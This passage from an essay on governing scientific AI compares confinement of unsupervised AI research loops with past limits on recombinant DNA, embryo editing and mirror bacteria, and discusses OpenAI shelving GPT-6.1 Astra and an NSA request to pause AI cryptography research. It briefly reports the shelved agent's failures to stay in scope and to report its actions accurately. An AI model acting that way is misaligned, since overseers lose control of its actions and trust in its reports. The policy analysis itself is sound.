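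Recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is the closest parallel to scientific AI because the potential rewards were so large. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop some of these experiments, fearing that altered bacteria might spread disease. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded. A university that refused to follow them could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would comply.

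The rules stayed in force during a fierce race to make human insulin, but they changed how the competitors worked. Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules treated synthetic DNA more leniently than DNA from human cells. A Harvard team that used natural DNA flew to England to work in a high-security laboratory, only to find that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers working on the rat gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, and the public learned of the incident months later from a report in *Science*.

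Companies would probably find similar ways around a confinement rule. If a chemist had to approve every batch, a company could define a batch as a month of work. The Asilomar rules were harder to evade because an inspector could see whether a sealed cabinet met the standard. They also got looser as evidence of safety accumulated, which gave scientists a reason to be patient. Advocates of confinement could likewise propose longer runs for agents that had passed outside audits.

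A breach of the limit on embryo editing is hard to hide forever if it produces children, whereas a company that skips a chemist's review leaves a trace only in its own logs. Even so, detection can come too late to prevent the breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, just after *MIT Technology Review* found his trial in a public registry. Several American scientists had known about his plans and had not raised a public alarm. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The restraint on embryo editing may also be weakening as investors take an interest. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study the technique.

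The call not to build mirror-image bacteria is more recent. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use mostly one form of each. A bacterium made from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause irreversible harm, and some of them gave up work they had hoped would lead to one. They supported further research on mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. Nobody was close to building the bacterium, so the agreement has required scientists to give up little, and no competitor has yet had the chance to profit by breaking it.

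If laboratories agreed to confine every scientific AI, the rewards for breaking the agreement would be large, as they were with recombinant DNA, and breaches would be even harder to detect than secret embryo editing. A narrower agreement looks more promising. Laboratories could forbid unsupervised loops for work on dangerous viruses and toxins, and leave the rest to each company. This would place almost no burden on most drug makers. It would also cover the experiments where an accident is most likely to hurt everyone. In the race models, these are the cases where competitors have a selfish reason to hold back together.

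### Two decisions in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already paid to train and planned to release in October, though no law required it to. By catching the model's problems with staying in scope and reporting its actions before release, OpenAI spared each customer from having to find them separately.

But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after news of the decision. It had given up one version and some time, but kept developing and selling agents. The decision may also have helped its business. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to reassure governments about their models, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that month. Earlier in September, OpenAI had limited the strongest hacking abilities of a previous Astra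 model to trusted testers. The shelving is good evidence that a leading company will accept a delay of weeks to fix a faulty agent. Confinement would require much more, since a company would have to give up even agents that pass the tests.

In the second case, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, *The New York Times* reported in early December. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The NSA reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team in contact with the agency.

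The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that "American labs are not the only research labs," and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

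The restrictions do have drawbacks for the companies. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two new attacks in detail, which drew attention to its model and gave other researchers useful knowledge. By December, neither company would reveal even the exact dates of its discoveries. They also moved the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that the government and the companies coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

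The argument against pausing has some force in this case. The weaknesses already existed, so a foreign laboratory could find them whatever the Americans did, and defenders needed to know which systems to replace. The argument is much weaker for a laboratory that makes a dangerous new virus, because the virus wouldn't otherwise exist. Yet a drug company could make the same argument about foreign rivals to defend an unsupervised loop. If it followed the two companies' example, it would withhold the recipe for anything dangerous it found and keep the loop running.
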